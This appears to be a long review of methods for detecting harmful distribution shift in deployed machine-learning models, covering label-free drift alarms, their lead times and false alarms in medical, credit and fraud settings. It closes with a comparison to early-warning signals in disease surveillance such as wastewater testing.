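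Garg and colleagues estimate accuracy using a confidence threshold. Suppose the bank's model has 92% accuracy on old labelled cases. The bank finds the confidence level below which 8% of those cases fall, say 0.65. If 11% of this month's cases fall below 0.65, the bank estimates this month's accuracy at 89%. On a range of image and text datasets, they found that this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. But there is no general reason for the old threshold to suit new data, and they stress that their method must fail on some shifts.

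*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) describes a common cause of failure, in which confidence that was reliable on one population frequently becomes unreliable on another, even under covariate shift. The worst errors are those the model makes with high confidence. For example, if a gang starts to submit forged payslips that imitate the bank's safest customers, the model's average confidence rises while its accuracy falls.

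### Disagreement between models

If several models fit the old data equally well but start to make conflicting predictions about new applicants, some of them must be wrong, and the deployed model may be among them. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced D3M, which builds an alarm on this idea in three steps.

1. Train. The developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over scores in place of a single score. The average prediction serves as the deployed model, and random draws serve as alternative models.
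2. Calibrate. They take a batch of old inputs that the network did not train on and find the alternative that disagrees with the deployed model on the largest share of them. They repeat this for many batches and store the resulting shares.
3. Deploy. They compute the same maximum for a batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if it reaches the top α of the stored values. If 95% of the old batches had a maximum below 12% and today's maximum is 19%, a monitor with α = 5% raises an alarm.

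D3M does not need the training data after launch, which matters where privacy rules restrict how long a hospital or bank may use them.

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version that handles two classes and searches every model with low error on the old data. If none of these models disagrees with the deployed one more often on the new inputs than on the old, the chance of a false alarm is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the amount of training data. If the maximum disagreement rises, a large enough batch makes detection as likely as one wants. The required batch size is roughly proportional to 1/(ξ − 2ε)², where ξ is the largest rise in disagreement for any one alternative and ε is the deployed model's original error rate. If ξ is 30%, a model with a 10% error rate needs about four times as many inputs as one with 5%.

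The link between disagreement and harm is less secure. If P(Y | X) has not changed and the deployed model gets worse, the true rule is an alternative that now disagrees with it more often, so harm always produces extra disagreement. But extra disagreement does not always mean harm, because models can also disagree about new cases that the deployed one judges correctly. Nguyen and colleagues offer a lemma for inferring harm from disagreement, but its condition cannot be met. It requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, and that distance is the most that any event's probability can change. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether an alarm means harm.

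The table gives the share of harmful shifts detected from 50 new inputs, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that retrains models at every check and needs the training data.

| Method | Heart-disease records | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with a learned similarity score | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 98% | 4% | 59% |
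| Black-box shift detection | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The photographs came from a new collection made to resemble the original one. The general tests raised alarms on them about as rarely as they would have on unchanged data, while the two disagreement methods detected most of the shifts. D3M's detection rate was also erratic on the heart-disease records, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs, and it was lower with 20 inputs than with 10.

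D3M cannot detect a pure concept shift, because the distribution of inputs does not change. It can also fail when the deployed model is poorly trained. If some alternative models already disagreed widely with the deployed model on the old data, the stored maximum is so high that disagreement on new data does not exceed it. Nguyen and colleagues prove that detection then becomes about as rare as false alarms.

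### Learned error estimators

Many models make errors on predictable kinds of input. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error from the inputs. This can be easier than the original task, because the second model can learn that the bank's model misjudges self-employed applicants without learning which of them will default.

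The second model only has to rank cases roughly by error. Using old labelled data, the developers choose a cut-off for the predicted error so that at most 20% of the cases above it actually have low error. After launch, they track the share of new cases above the cut-off and raise an alarm when it has risen by more than chance allows. They test this with a statistical bound that stays valid under continuous checking.

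Amoukou and colleagues tested this on 7,273 artificial shifts in four datasets. They withheld part of the population from training, so that the first model performed poorly on it, then gradually brought those cases back. The second models were weak and explained at most about a quarter of the variation in errors. Even so, the method detected 83% of the shifts that the same test detected when given the true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. Shifts between real populations were harder to detect. For models trained on one US state's 2014 census data and applied to other states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began. Only 1.9% of its alarms were false, so an alarm is strong evidence of a harmful shift, but the method misses too many shifts for the absence of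 an alarm to show that accuracy has held.

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that cases the first model predicts accurately but that score above the cut-off do not become more common. If the bank starts to seek out self-employed accountants, whose files resemble those of other self-employed people but who are easy to judge, the alarm will be false. The method can also miss real harm. If a change in the law makes the bank misjudge salaried staff, whom the second model scores as easy, the share of cases above the cut-off will not change.

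### Adding a few true labels

Lenders have to wait for loan outcomes, but in some applications true labels can be collected right away with some effort. A bank that screens card payments for fraud can phone a hundred customers and ask whether they made the payment. Zhang and colleagues' prediction-powered risk monitoring can use such a sample. It builds on *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the general technique of correcting machine predictions with a small labelled sample.

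Let f be the screening model and let a helper model, perhaps a larger and slower one, guess a label ỹ for every payment. The loss ℓ is 1 if f's prediction differs from a given label and 0 if it matches. With N unchecked and n checked payments, the estimated error rate is

R̂ = (η/N) Σ ℓ(f(xⱼ), ỹⱼ) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) − (η/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), ỹᵢ)

The first sum runs over the unchecked payments and the other two over the checked ones. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the helper.

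Suppose η = 1 and f disagrees with the helper on 6% of 1,000 unchecked payments. Among the 100 checked payments, f disagrees with the helper on 5 but is actually wrong on 9, so the disagreement rate understates the error rate by four percentage points. The estimate R̂ is therefore 6% + 9% − 5% = 10%. If the checked payments are a random sample, the two terms involving the helper cancel on average, and R̂ is an unbiased estimate of the true error rate no matter how bad the helper is.

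Suppose fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary purchases so well that the mix of payments looks the same. Both models behave as they did before, so the helper's terms stay at 6% and 5%. But the phone calls now reveal 20 errors instead of 9, and the estimate rises to 21%. The proof that such a change is invisible no longer applies, because the middle term contains Y. The bank needs fewer labels to detect a larger change. By the CUSUM formula, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8% took about 1,425 labelled cases to detect, but a jump from 5% to 30% would take only about 36.

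The helper makes the estimate more precise. With a true error rate of 8%, 100 labels alone give a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. If the helper implies a similar error rate and its losses have a correlation of 0.7 with the true ones, the best η is 0.64 and the standard error falls to 2.0 points, the same as the bank would get by phoning 180 customers without the helper. At a correlation of 0.3, setting η to 1 would make the estimate less precise than using the labels alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep re-estimating the best η from recent data.

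In an image-recognition test, a monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step while the images became noisier. The model's average loss crossed the permitted limit at step 600. The monitor using both kinds of data raised an alarm at about step 760 and one using only labelled data at about step 800, while one using only unlabelled data never did. For a language model answering questions, the loss crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with both kinds of data and 530 with labelled data alone. The few labels were therefore enough to detect both changes, and adding unlabelled data shortened the delay by between a tenth and a fifth.

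The cancellation depends on random sampling. If fraud moves to customers who never answer the phone, the estimate will miss it.

CDSeer, a detector by Pham and colleagues, uses scarce labels differently. It groups recent inputs into clusters, and experts label a sample from each, about 1% of cases at most. CDSeer spreads those labels to similar cases, trains an "inspector" model on them, and raises an alarm when the inspector's predictions increasingly differ from the deployed model's. In a trial on data from the telecoms company Ericsson, it had 57.1% better precision than a leading rival and used 99% fewer labels. The sample could still miss a concept shift confined to a small part of a large cluster.

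### Counterfactual model testing

Reweighting old cases assumes that a change in the recorded inputs reflects a change in the population. The change may instead come from a fault in the bank's own software, like the release that put monthly income in a field meant for yearly income. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes reproducing the fault on old data with known outcomes. The bank would divide the incomes in its old files by twelve, rerun the model and count the wrong predictions.

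The method also reweights the old cases so that fields the fault did not touch, such as age and region, match the current mix of applicants. Together, the two steps estimate the model's current performance. Repeating the test with one fault undone estimates what repairing it would gain. Leest and colleagues simulated six faults:

- a field that goes missing
- a failed lookup that blanks a whole group of fields
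- an out-of-date snapshot of user activity
- a stream of events that runs late
- a changed conversion of one field
- a software update that alters several fields at once

How well reweighting estimates accuracy can depend on why the data changed. In one simulation, a model predicted which subscribers would leave a music-streaming service, and a failed lookup set the recorded listening of half the users to zero. Ordinary reweighting treated them as inactive users, who often do leave, and its estimate of the model's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was off by 0.16. Assuming no change at all would have given an error of 0.09. When users really did listen less, the error from reweighting was 0.01.

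The next table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when data went missing while the population also changed.

| Method | Twelve benchmark tasks | Streaming subscribers | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Reweight only | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
| Reproduce the fault and reweight | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

The combined method was not always best. For the F1 score on loan defaults, its error was 3.39 points, compared with 2.90 for assuming no change.

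The estimates of repair gains may be more useful to engineers, who often face several data alerts at once. In a simulated twelve-week deployment of the streaming model, a failed lookup affected many users in week 6, but repairing it would have gained little. In week 9, correcting the units of payment amounts was the most valuable repair. The combined method identified this repair, but a version without reweighting estimated its gain as slightly below zero.

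These results come from favourable conditions, since in the main experiments Leest and colleagues introduced the faults themselves and gave the method information on which ones were present. Its errors grew when they withheld some of that information. The method also assumes that the relation between the untouched fields and the outcomes stays the same, so it fails under concept shift. In week 8 of the simulated deployment, the streaming model's performance dropped sharply as the rate of departures nearly doubled from the week before. The estimate missed this drop, which the injected faults did not cause and which remains unexplained. The labels that revealed it took 37 days to arrive.

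## Do drift alarms come before accuracy falls?

Once late labels arrive, a bank can look back and date two events: the first drift alarm and the fall in accuracy. There are four possible outcomes:

- Alarm before harm: the bank had some warning.
- Alarm without harm: the data changed but accuracy held, or nothing changed at all.
- Harm without alarm: accuracy fell while the monitor stayed silent.
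- Alarm only after harm: the monitor confirmed a loss that had already begun.

Few studies record both when the detector raised an alarm and when accuracy fell. Most report only whether there was an alarm, so there is far more evidence about alarms with no fall in accuracy than about early warning.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

One of the largest tests on real data is in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024). It used 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 patients from January 2016 to December 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A neural network scored each image for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. Software extracted the true labels from the radiologists' written reports.

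Kore and colleagues measured performance mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which they computed for each finding and then averaged. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with a disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Kore and colleagues also ran three detectors that need no labels, all using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). One compared the images, after a second network had compressed each to 512 numbers. Another compared the classifier's 14 outputs, and the third combined images and outputs. To study the pandemic, they sampled 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between them, and moved both periods forward through time.

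The combined detector caught both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, although the average AUROC stayed stable through that wave. It caught them late, when radiologists could already see the change because an unusual pattern of lung damage had become common and patients with other diseases were staying away.

The drift may have done harm that the score did not measure. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings the model was scored on, so failing to recognise it could not lower the score directly. Kore and colleagues also warn that drift can corrupt the labels that software extracts from reports, which would hide a real loss of accuracy.

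The detectors needed many images to detect a change. In a separate experiment, Kore and colleagues added extra men to the newer sample. With 4,000 images per sample, the combined detector found a significant change once the extra men made up 40% of the newer sample. With 500 images per sample, it found no significant change, even at 50%. The dataset averages about 131 images a day, so the whole hospital system would need about a month to collect 4,000. Sensitivity also varied by group, for unclear reasons. An extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took an extra 30%.

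In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, an overlapping team (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but a 14-day rolling window detected shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's lockdown. Whether there was an alarm therefore depended on the choice of window, and even the 14-day window detected the pandemic only after it was widely known.

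### What a stable average can hide

An average over 14 findings can hide a large change in one of them, as with the bank's self-employed borrowers. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for some individual findings changed more. Tracking every finding separately would catch more of these changes, but the separate scores are noisy and someone has to read them all.

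AUROC can also stay stable because it depends only on how the model ranks cases. If every risk score halved, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a hospital that acts on scores above 0.5 would miss many patients.

Rare outcomes make the problem worse. Suppose 100 of 10,000 surgical patients die, and a model flags 60 of them along with 1% of the survivors. Its precision is 60 out of 159, or 38%. If it starts to flag 4% of survivors, its precision drops to 13%, even though the false-positive rate, which is used to calculate the AUROC, rises by only three percentage points.

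Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, observed this pattern at a German university hospital. They trained 269 models on surgical patients from 2014 to 2019, then tested them on patients from January to March 2020 and from April to May 2020. From the first test period to the second, the mean AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, fell from 0.22 to 0.07. About 1% of patients died in each period. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, also about deaths around surgery, describes a drastic loss of precision and recall in models whose AUROC hardly changed.

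The inputs also changed in Kagerbauer and colleagues' data. The main input fields showed no significant difference from the old data in early 2020, but all of them differed in April and May. A drift monitor would probably have raised an alarm, but the analysis combines those two months, so we can't tell whether the alarm would have come before accuracy fell. The size of the drop is also uncertain, even though 269 models were tested, because they were all tested on the same later group, in which only 22 patients died.

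A model can also become less useful without getting worse at ranking cases. *A Prospective Observational Study* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021) followed a model that looked for COVID-19 in X-rays at 12 US hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.70 in both the first week and weeks 8 to 19, while the share of patients with the disease fell from 20.4% to 4.8%. At a fixed cut-off, precision falls as the disease becomes rarer, for the same reason that the bank's precision rose when defaults doubled.

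The same thing happens outside medicine. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a malware detector month by month after its training period. Its AUROC never fell below 0.9986, but a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total, and the detector caught 70% to 96% of it, compared with 97% to 99% for known families. The paper recommends monitoring how often the threshold triggers an alert, which requires no labels.

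### Alarms without harm

With real data, it is hard to prove that a change was harmless. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) therefore constructed a change that could not affect the model's predictions.

The two main chest X-ray classifiers turn each image into an internal representation h, a list of 1,024 numbers. The last layer computes the output scores as z = Wh + b, where W is a table of fixed weights and b is a list of constants. If Wδ = 0, adding δ to h doesn't change z. For example, if the only output were h₁ + h₂, adding 5 to h₁ and subtracting 5 from h₂ wouldn't change it. Because the classifiers have far more internal numbers than outputs, many nonzero choices of δ satisfy Wδ = 0.

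Badea and colleagues applied changes of this kind in three sizes to each classifier. All 18 outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. A monitor comparing internal representations raised an alarm in all six cases, and one comparing outputs raised none. The changes were no larger than those from ordinary image alterations.

They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, using ten kinds of change, including brightness, blur, noise and rotation, at three strengths each. Across both classifiers, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, both had false-alarm rates of 3% to 7%. The higher alarm rate does not make the representation monitor a better warning of harm, because it responds just as readily to changes that don't affect the model's predictions.

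*A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) found no association in business data between drift in forecasting models' inputs or predictions and changes in their performance. However, the models performed well throughout, so there was no real deterioration that the drift scores could have predicted.

Some alarms don't even require drift. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing changed. One detector was the population stability index, which is common in credit scoring. It sorts a field into bins and computes

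PSI = Σ (nᵢ − oᵢ) ln(nᵢ/oᵢ)

where oᵢ and nᵢ are the shares of old and new cases in bin i. Users often treat a value above 0.2 as drift. With 50 new cases a day, the index raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 150 cases it did so on about 12 days, and with 200 on fewer than two. For ten bins and 50 cases, random variation alone gives an average index of about 0.18, so it takes little to cross the threshold.

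MMD gave almost no false alarms in Singh's experiment, but it missed nearly all the artificial changes in age. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of one field at a time, detected up to 90% of days with drift and had at most 0.4 false-alarm days a month. These results come from one dataset, and changing only one field favours a test that checks fields separately.

### Does more drift mean more harm?

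A drift score would still be useful if larger values reliably meant larger losses in performance. Leest and colleagues say that drift metrics correlate only weakly with performance loss, and cite two studies of practitioners. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), by the same team, used focus groups with 37 practitioners at seven organisations. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) used interviews with machine-learning engineers. The claim therefore summarises practitioners' experience and is not a measured correlation.

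Direct measurements give mixed results. In *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023), a classifier identified sentences about shopping, and its performance fell as the MMD between its development data and each month's data rose. But the paper compared drift and performance within the same month, so it doesn't show whether drift rose before performance fell. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) tested a system that combined several signals to decide when a model needed attention. Removing the error rate, which depends on labels that arrive late, caused the largest loss of performance, and removing the monitor of input distributions caused the second largest.

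Badea and colleagues tested whether drift scores could predict the size of the harm. For each score, they fitted a simple rule relating it to the harm from nine kinds of image alteration on one classifier, then tested the rule on the tenth kind with the other classifier. They mainly measured harm by the rise in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The table shows each rule's average error divided by the average error from always guessing the average harm, so values below 1 mean that the drift score helped.

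| Drift score | Harm to Brier score | Harm to AUROC | Harm to F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average representation | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD on representations | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Change in average probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

The change in average probabilities was the best predictor of harm to the Brier score, which is itself computed from those probabilities, and more than halved the prediction error. It was the worst predictor for AUROC and F1, where it did worse than guessing. MMD on the probabilities was never the best predictor, but it was the only score in the table that helped with all three measures. Badea and colleagues had planned statistical tests only for the Brier score, so the AUROC and F1 results are exploratory.

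The two main classifiers also had AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the 0.75 that the study plan required, but Badea and colleagues kept them. They later repeated the work with two classifiers that scored 0.765 and 0.772, and found the same contrast between representation and output alarms. But the representation scores now helped predict harm to the Brier score, which they had not done in the main experiment, so that earlier result may not be general. All 30 alterations were simulated, and simulated blur may not resemble the image changes caused by a hospital's new scanner.

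### Harm without an alarm, or before it

Badea and colleagues also shifted the outputs of the two additional classifiers directly, using the smallest change in the representation that would produce each shift. The two larger shifts worsened the Brier score and triggered the output monitor every time, but never triggered the representation monitor. The representation monitor can therefore miss a harmful change that is too small a part of the representation to stand out, even though it raises an alarm at large changes that have no effect.

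Real monitors miss known changes too. In Subasri and colleagues' study, two hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, with a more sensitive one, and the detector found no shift. Subasri and colleagues report no loss of accuracy from this change, so the lack of an alarm may have been correct. The detector did find shifts when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests. After those changes, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease was 0.12 lower. The study does not report whether the alarms came before the losses.

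An alarm that relies on the model's errors can only come after accuracy has begun to fall. In *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on supply-chain forecasting, such a detector caught 92% of drift events but took 12 days to distinguish them from normal variation. Even mild drift raised the forecast error from 4.8% to 12.6% of total demand. False alarms triggered retraining about once a month.

Label-free detectors can also be late, because they have to collect enough cases. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on others. One classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Detectors generally found the shift more often when they compared 64 images at a time instead of 16. But the study timed only the computation, not the wait for images. A drone that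 takes one usable photograph a minute would need over an hour to collect 64. Methods that judge each image individually avoid this wait, but they distinguished familiar from unfamiliar images only moderately well.

### Measured lead times

Very few studies report how long before harm an alarm came. *LEAD-Drift* (2026) reports an average warning of 53.62 minutes, but that is before a network failure, not before a model loses accuracy. Singh measures the time from the start of drift to the alarm, which doesn't show when harm would follow.

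*Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) measured lead time against a model's own performance. Its models classify graphs, which are networks of points and links, such as accounts linked by payments. Each model is guaranteed to propose a set of labels that contains the true one 90% of the time, and harm begins when the actual rate drops below that. The monitor uses a second model to estimate how much the first relies on each link.

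Suppose a fraud model can recognise a gang by either its shared phone numbers or its circular payments. If the gang stops sharing phone numbers, the predictions stay correct because the circular payments remain. But the model now relies on different evidence, and the monitor can detect that. Accuracy falls only when the gang changes its payments as well, so the time between the two changes is the most warning the monitor could give.

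In simulations of four kinds of gradual change, the alarm came a median of 8 to 14.5 steps before the guarantee failed. For one of the four, Szandala and Raczkowski's original signal raised its alarm 14 steps too late, and the early alarm came from a second signal they added afterward. The alarm gave no advance warning when both patterns disappeared at once. The lead also depended on whether the model had a good fallback. For three of the gradual changes, the original signal gave median leads of 14 to 29 steps in models with a good fallback. In models without one, the median alarm came 3.5 steps after the harm.

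In all 30 runs, the original signal also missed a harmful change in the background density of links. This change broke the guarantee without altering which links the model relied on.

Szandala and Raczkowski then used real Bitcoin transactions and introduced a change in two stages. They first removed well-connected transactions from the networks and later made illicit transactions look like legal ones. The alarm came a median of 27 steps before accuracy fell, and there were no false alarms in 15 runs without drift. However, they chose when the harmful stage began, which set the maximum possible warning. The steps also do not correspond to days or weeks.

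The same Bitcoin data contain one natural test, the sudden shutdown of a darknet market. The guarantee for illicit transactions collapsed, and none of the label-free signals raised an alarm before the shutdown or when it happened. Szandala and Raczkowski say that early warning has not yet been tested on gradual harm that occurs naturally in such data.

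## How does disease surveillance get ahead of case counts?

Epidemiologists have had many more chances than designers of model monitors to compare early signals with what followed, because respiratory infections return in waves and health agencies keep records of each wave.

### From infection to the official figures

After infection, a person may shed virus, feel ill, search the web for the symptoms, visit a doctor, take a test, appear in an official report, enter hospital and die. Each step produces its own data, though most people don't reach the last step and many skip one along the way.

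| Step | Indicator | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Shedding | Virus in sewage | Rain, heat, recovered people who still shed |
| Symptoms | Surveys about illness | Who chooses to answer |
| Web search | Volume of searches for symptoms | News coverage |
| Doctor or emergency visit | Syndromic data, sentinel clinics | Other illnesses with the same symptoms |
| Test | Positive tests, share of tests that are positive | Who can get a test |
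| Report | Official case count | Backlogs, new case definitions |
| Hospital admission | Admissions | Vaccination, severity of the current strain |
| Death | Death registrations | Quality of treatment |

Some indicators track what happens before anyone is infected. *Epidemic tracking and forecasting* describes a large US collection of COVID-19 indicators that includes mobility data from phone apps, which reflect the contacts that spread a virus.

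Indicators near the start of the chain give more warning but are less closely linked to disease. For example, a healthy person who reads about an outbreak may search for its symptoms. Sewage testing misses many infections. *Methodic aspects of influenza and respiratory syncytial virus detection in raw wastewater* (Geissler, Berndt and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 36% of people with influenza shed the virus in their stool, as did 14% of those with respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of chest infections in infants.

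*Syndromic data* count complaints, such as emergency visits for fever and cough, without waiting for a laboratory to confirm the cause. *Sentinel clinics* are selected practices that regularly test patients and report the results. Their figures are easier to compare over time than general case counts, but they don't necessarily come earlier. *High-Resolution Wastewater-Based Surveillance of Three Influenza Seasons (2022–2025)* compared data from Munich's sentinel practices with the cases that laboratories must report by law, and the influenza seasons started and ended at the same time in both. An alert doctor may notice something odd before any of these counts changes.

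### Baselines and thresholds

Agencies use *aberration-detection* algorithms to decide whether a count is unusual. Each needs a baseline (the count expected in normal conditions) and a threshold above it. One common rule comes from the Early Aberration Reporting System of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It takes the mean daily count over seven recent days, skipping the two days just before today, and raises an alarm if today's count is more than three standard deviations above that mean.

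Suppose a hospital had 20, 24, 18, 22, 25, 19 and 26 emergency visits for fever and cough on the seven baseline days. The mean is 22 and the standard deviation 3.2, so the threshold is 31.6. If the next two days bring 28 and 30 visits and today brings 33, the rule raises an alarm. Without the two-day gap, the baseline would include the 28 and 30 visits from the outbreak's gradual rise. The threshold would then be 37.5, and today's 33 visits would not raise an alarm.

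Seven days of counts give only a rough estimate of normal variation. If the baseline were known exactly, a limit of three standard deviations would produce a false alarm about once every 740 days. With a baseline estimated from seven days, it produces one about every 65 days, even if the daily counts are independent and normally distributed.

A short baseline also doesn't account for seasons, so every winter looks like an outbreak. The Farrington algorithm, developed in Britain for weekly reports of infections, compares the current week's count with counts from the same week in each of the past five years and the three weeks on either side. It fits a trend to those 35 weeks and gives less weight to weeks that had outbreaks, which would otherwise raise the threshold and hide new ones.

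The CUSUM detector also needs a baseline. In *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy*, Ocagli, Zambito and colleagues (2025) used the series mean as the baseline for two CUSUM charts, one for the amount of virus in sewage and one for changes in case numbers. The limits were 2.782 standard deviations for sewage and four for cases. The case chart crossed its limit on 19 January 2022, two days after the highest case peak they list.

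### How far ahead is sewage?

Ocagli and colleagues used samples from ten treatment plants and report that peaks in sewage came an average of 5.2 days before peaks in cases. The average covers five pairs of peaks in December 2021 and January 2022, with gaps of 6, 4, 6, 4 and 6 days. All five case peaks fell on Mondays, and the sewage peaks all fell on Tuesdays or Thursdays. A Tuesday is six days before the next Monday and a Thursday is four, so the regular lead may be due in large part to the days of the week on which the peaks fell.

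The five pairs also belong to a single wave. If we match the highest sewage reading, on 4 January, with the highest case peak, on 17 January, the lead is 13 days. When peaks are matched the same way, hospitalised cases followed sewage by only 4.25 days, which would put hospital admissions ahead of positive tests. Nobody can recognise a peak until the numbers start to fall, so a lead between peaks does not show how early an alarm would have come.

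The lead was much shorter at a 600-pupil school campus in New York State. *Precision public health in schools enabled by wastewater surveillance* (Kappus-Kron, Chatila and colleagues, 2024) compared 28 weekly sewage samples with 179 recorded cases. The sewage results correlated best with cases one day after sampling, and the correlation was zero by the fourth day.

*Estimating the COVID-19 prevalence from wastewater* (Mohring, Leithäuser and colleagues, 2024) compares virus levels in sewage with a better measure of infections than case reports. In the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate, up to 12,000 volunteers tested themselves once or twice a week, whether or not they felt ill. The share testing positive lagged the virus in sewage by 5.07 days, give or take 2.30. The paper still concludes that sewage offers no significant advantage over rapid tests in detecting a new wave, though its data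 covered only one complete wave.

Sewage data can also lag the usual surveillance. Geissler and colleagues cite a study of influenza in Cook County, Illinois, in which sewage lagged by about a week, and others in which it led by about ten days. In their own year of sampling at eight plants in Saxony, they found it hard to define any lead. *Correlations between Wastewater Concentrations of Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Viruses* (2026) reports that across 18 Californian sewer networks, sewage led positive influenza tests in three, lagged in three, and showed no clear lead or lag in twelve. For RSV, the share of tests that were positive led sewage in every county compared, possibly because infants catch RSV early in the season and their nappies don't go into the sewer.

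### Recent claims of longer leads

Two Chinese studies claim more warning than their data support. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 526 samples from the city of Zhengzhou for *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 for Early Warning* and report a ten-day lead over cases. They dated cases by the first symptoms, which usually appear within about four days of infection with recent variants. People cannot shed virus ten days before such symptoms, so the lead must have another explanation. It also appeared for only one of the two viral genes they measured.

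*Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 and Modeling of COVID-19 Infection Trends* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a warning window of 0 to 17 days in Fuzhou. But the association between the wastewater signal and estimated infections was strongest on the day of sampling and weakened after that, and day 17 was the last day on which it was statistically significant. Infection levels change slowly, so today's sewage will correlate with cases two weeks from now even if it reflects only current infections.

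In Bethel, a remote Alaskan town of about 6,300 people, health workers tested most sewage samples on site the same day. Lefferts, Leary and colleagues (2026), in *Wastewater Respiratory Virus Surveillance in Remote Community, Alaska, USA, 2022–2024*, found that sewage readings best matched clinical tests at a lead of one day for the coronavirus and eight days for RSV. For influenza A in the first season, the best match was at ten days, the longest lead they tried. But a good average lead didn't guarantee early detection of any particular wave. Clinics detected influenza A on 21 October 2022, before it first appeared in sewage on 7 November, and one coronavirus peak in sewage came eight days after the clinical peak in January 2024.

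The longest lead over case counts is for whooping cough in Osaka. In *Early detection of pertussis related activity by wastewater surveillance* (2026), bacterial DNA in sewage began to rise 15 weeks before reported cases did. With other definitions of when a rise begins, the lead ranged from 4 to 16 weeks. The study did not test whether the sewage signal could have predicted the cases.

The most useful evidence comes from bulletins officials wrote at the time, which *Evaluation of the pilot wastewater surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in Norway* compares for autumn 2022. In weeks 37 and 38, Norway's main COVID-19 bulletin described infections as flat or slightly falling, while the sewage programme reported a slight rise. Over the next two weeks, the main bulletin still called the spread stable, although a new wave was beginning. But the sewage readings fluctuated from week to week, and staff could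 not tell at the time whether a higher value was a real increase.

### Subtracting the processing time

Most of these lead times are measured from the day of sampling, so the laboratory's time must be subtracted. At the care homes in Kentucky, whose laboratory closed at weekends, a five-day lead would shrink to about four days for a Tuesday sample and two for a Friday sample. At the New York school, couriers took samples to the laboratory overnight, so even with immediate analysis, the result would arrive on the same day as the positive tests it was supposed to predict.

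Clinical tests also take time to process. *Wastewater Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 at Long-Term Care Facilities* reports that laboratory tests on patients typically take 48 to 72 hours, and rapid tests 15 minutes to an hour. The same five-day lead would grow to six or seven days if the alternative were a laboratory test and the sewage sample were taken on a Tuesday. The school's one-day lead disappears because its pupils had rapid tests at home.

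### The lead depends on testing

Suppose sewage testing detects an infection on day 5, including laboratory time. If people take a rapid test when they first feel ill and report the result at once, the case also appears on day 5 and sewage testing has no lead. If they wait three days for an appointment and two more for a result, the case appears on day 10 and sewage testing leads by five days, even though it detected the infection no earlier.

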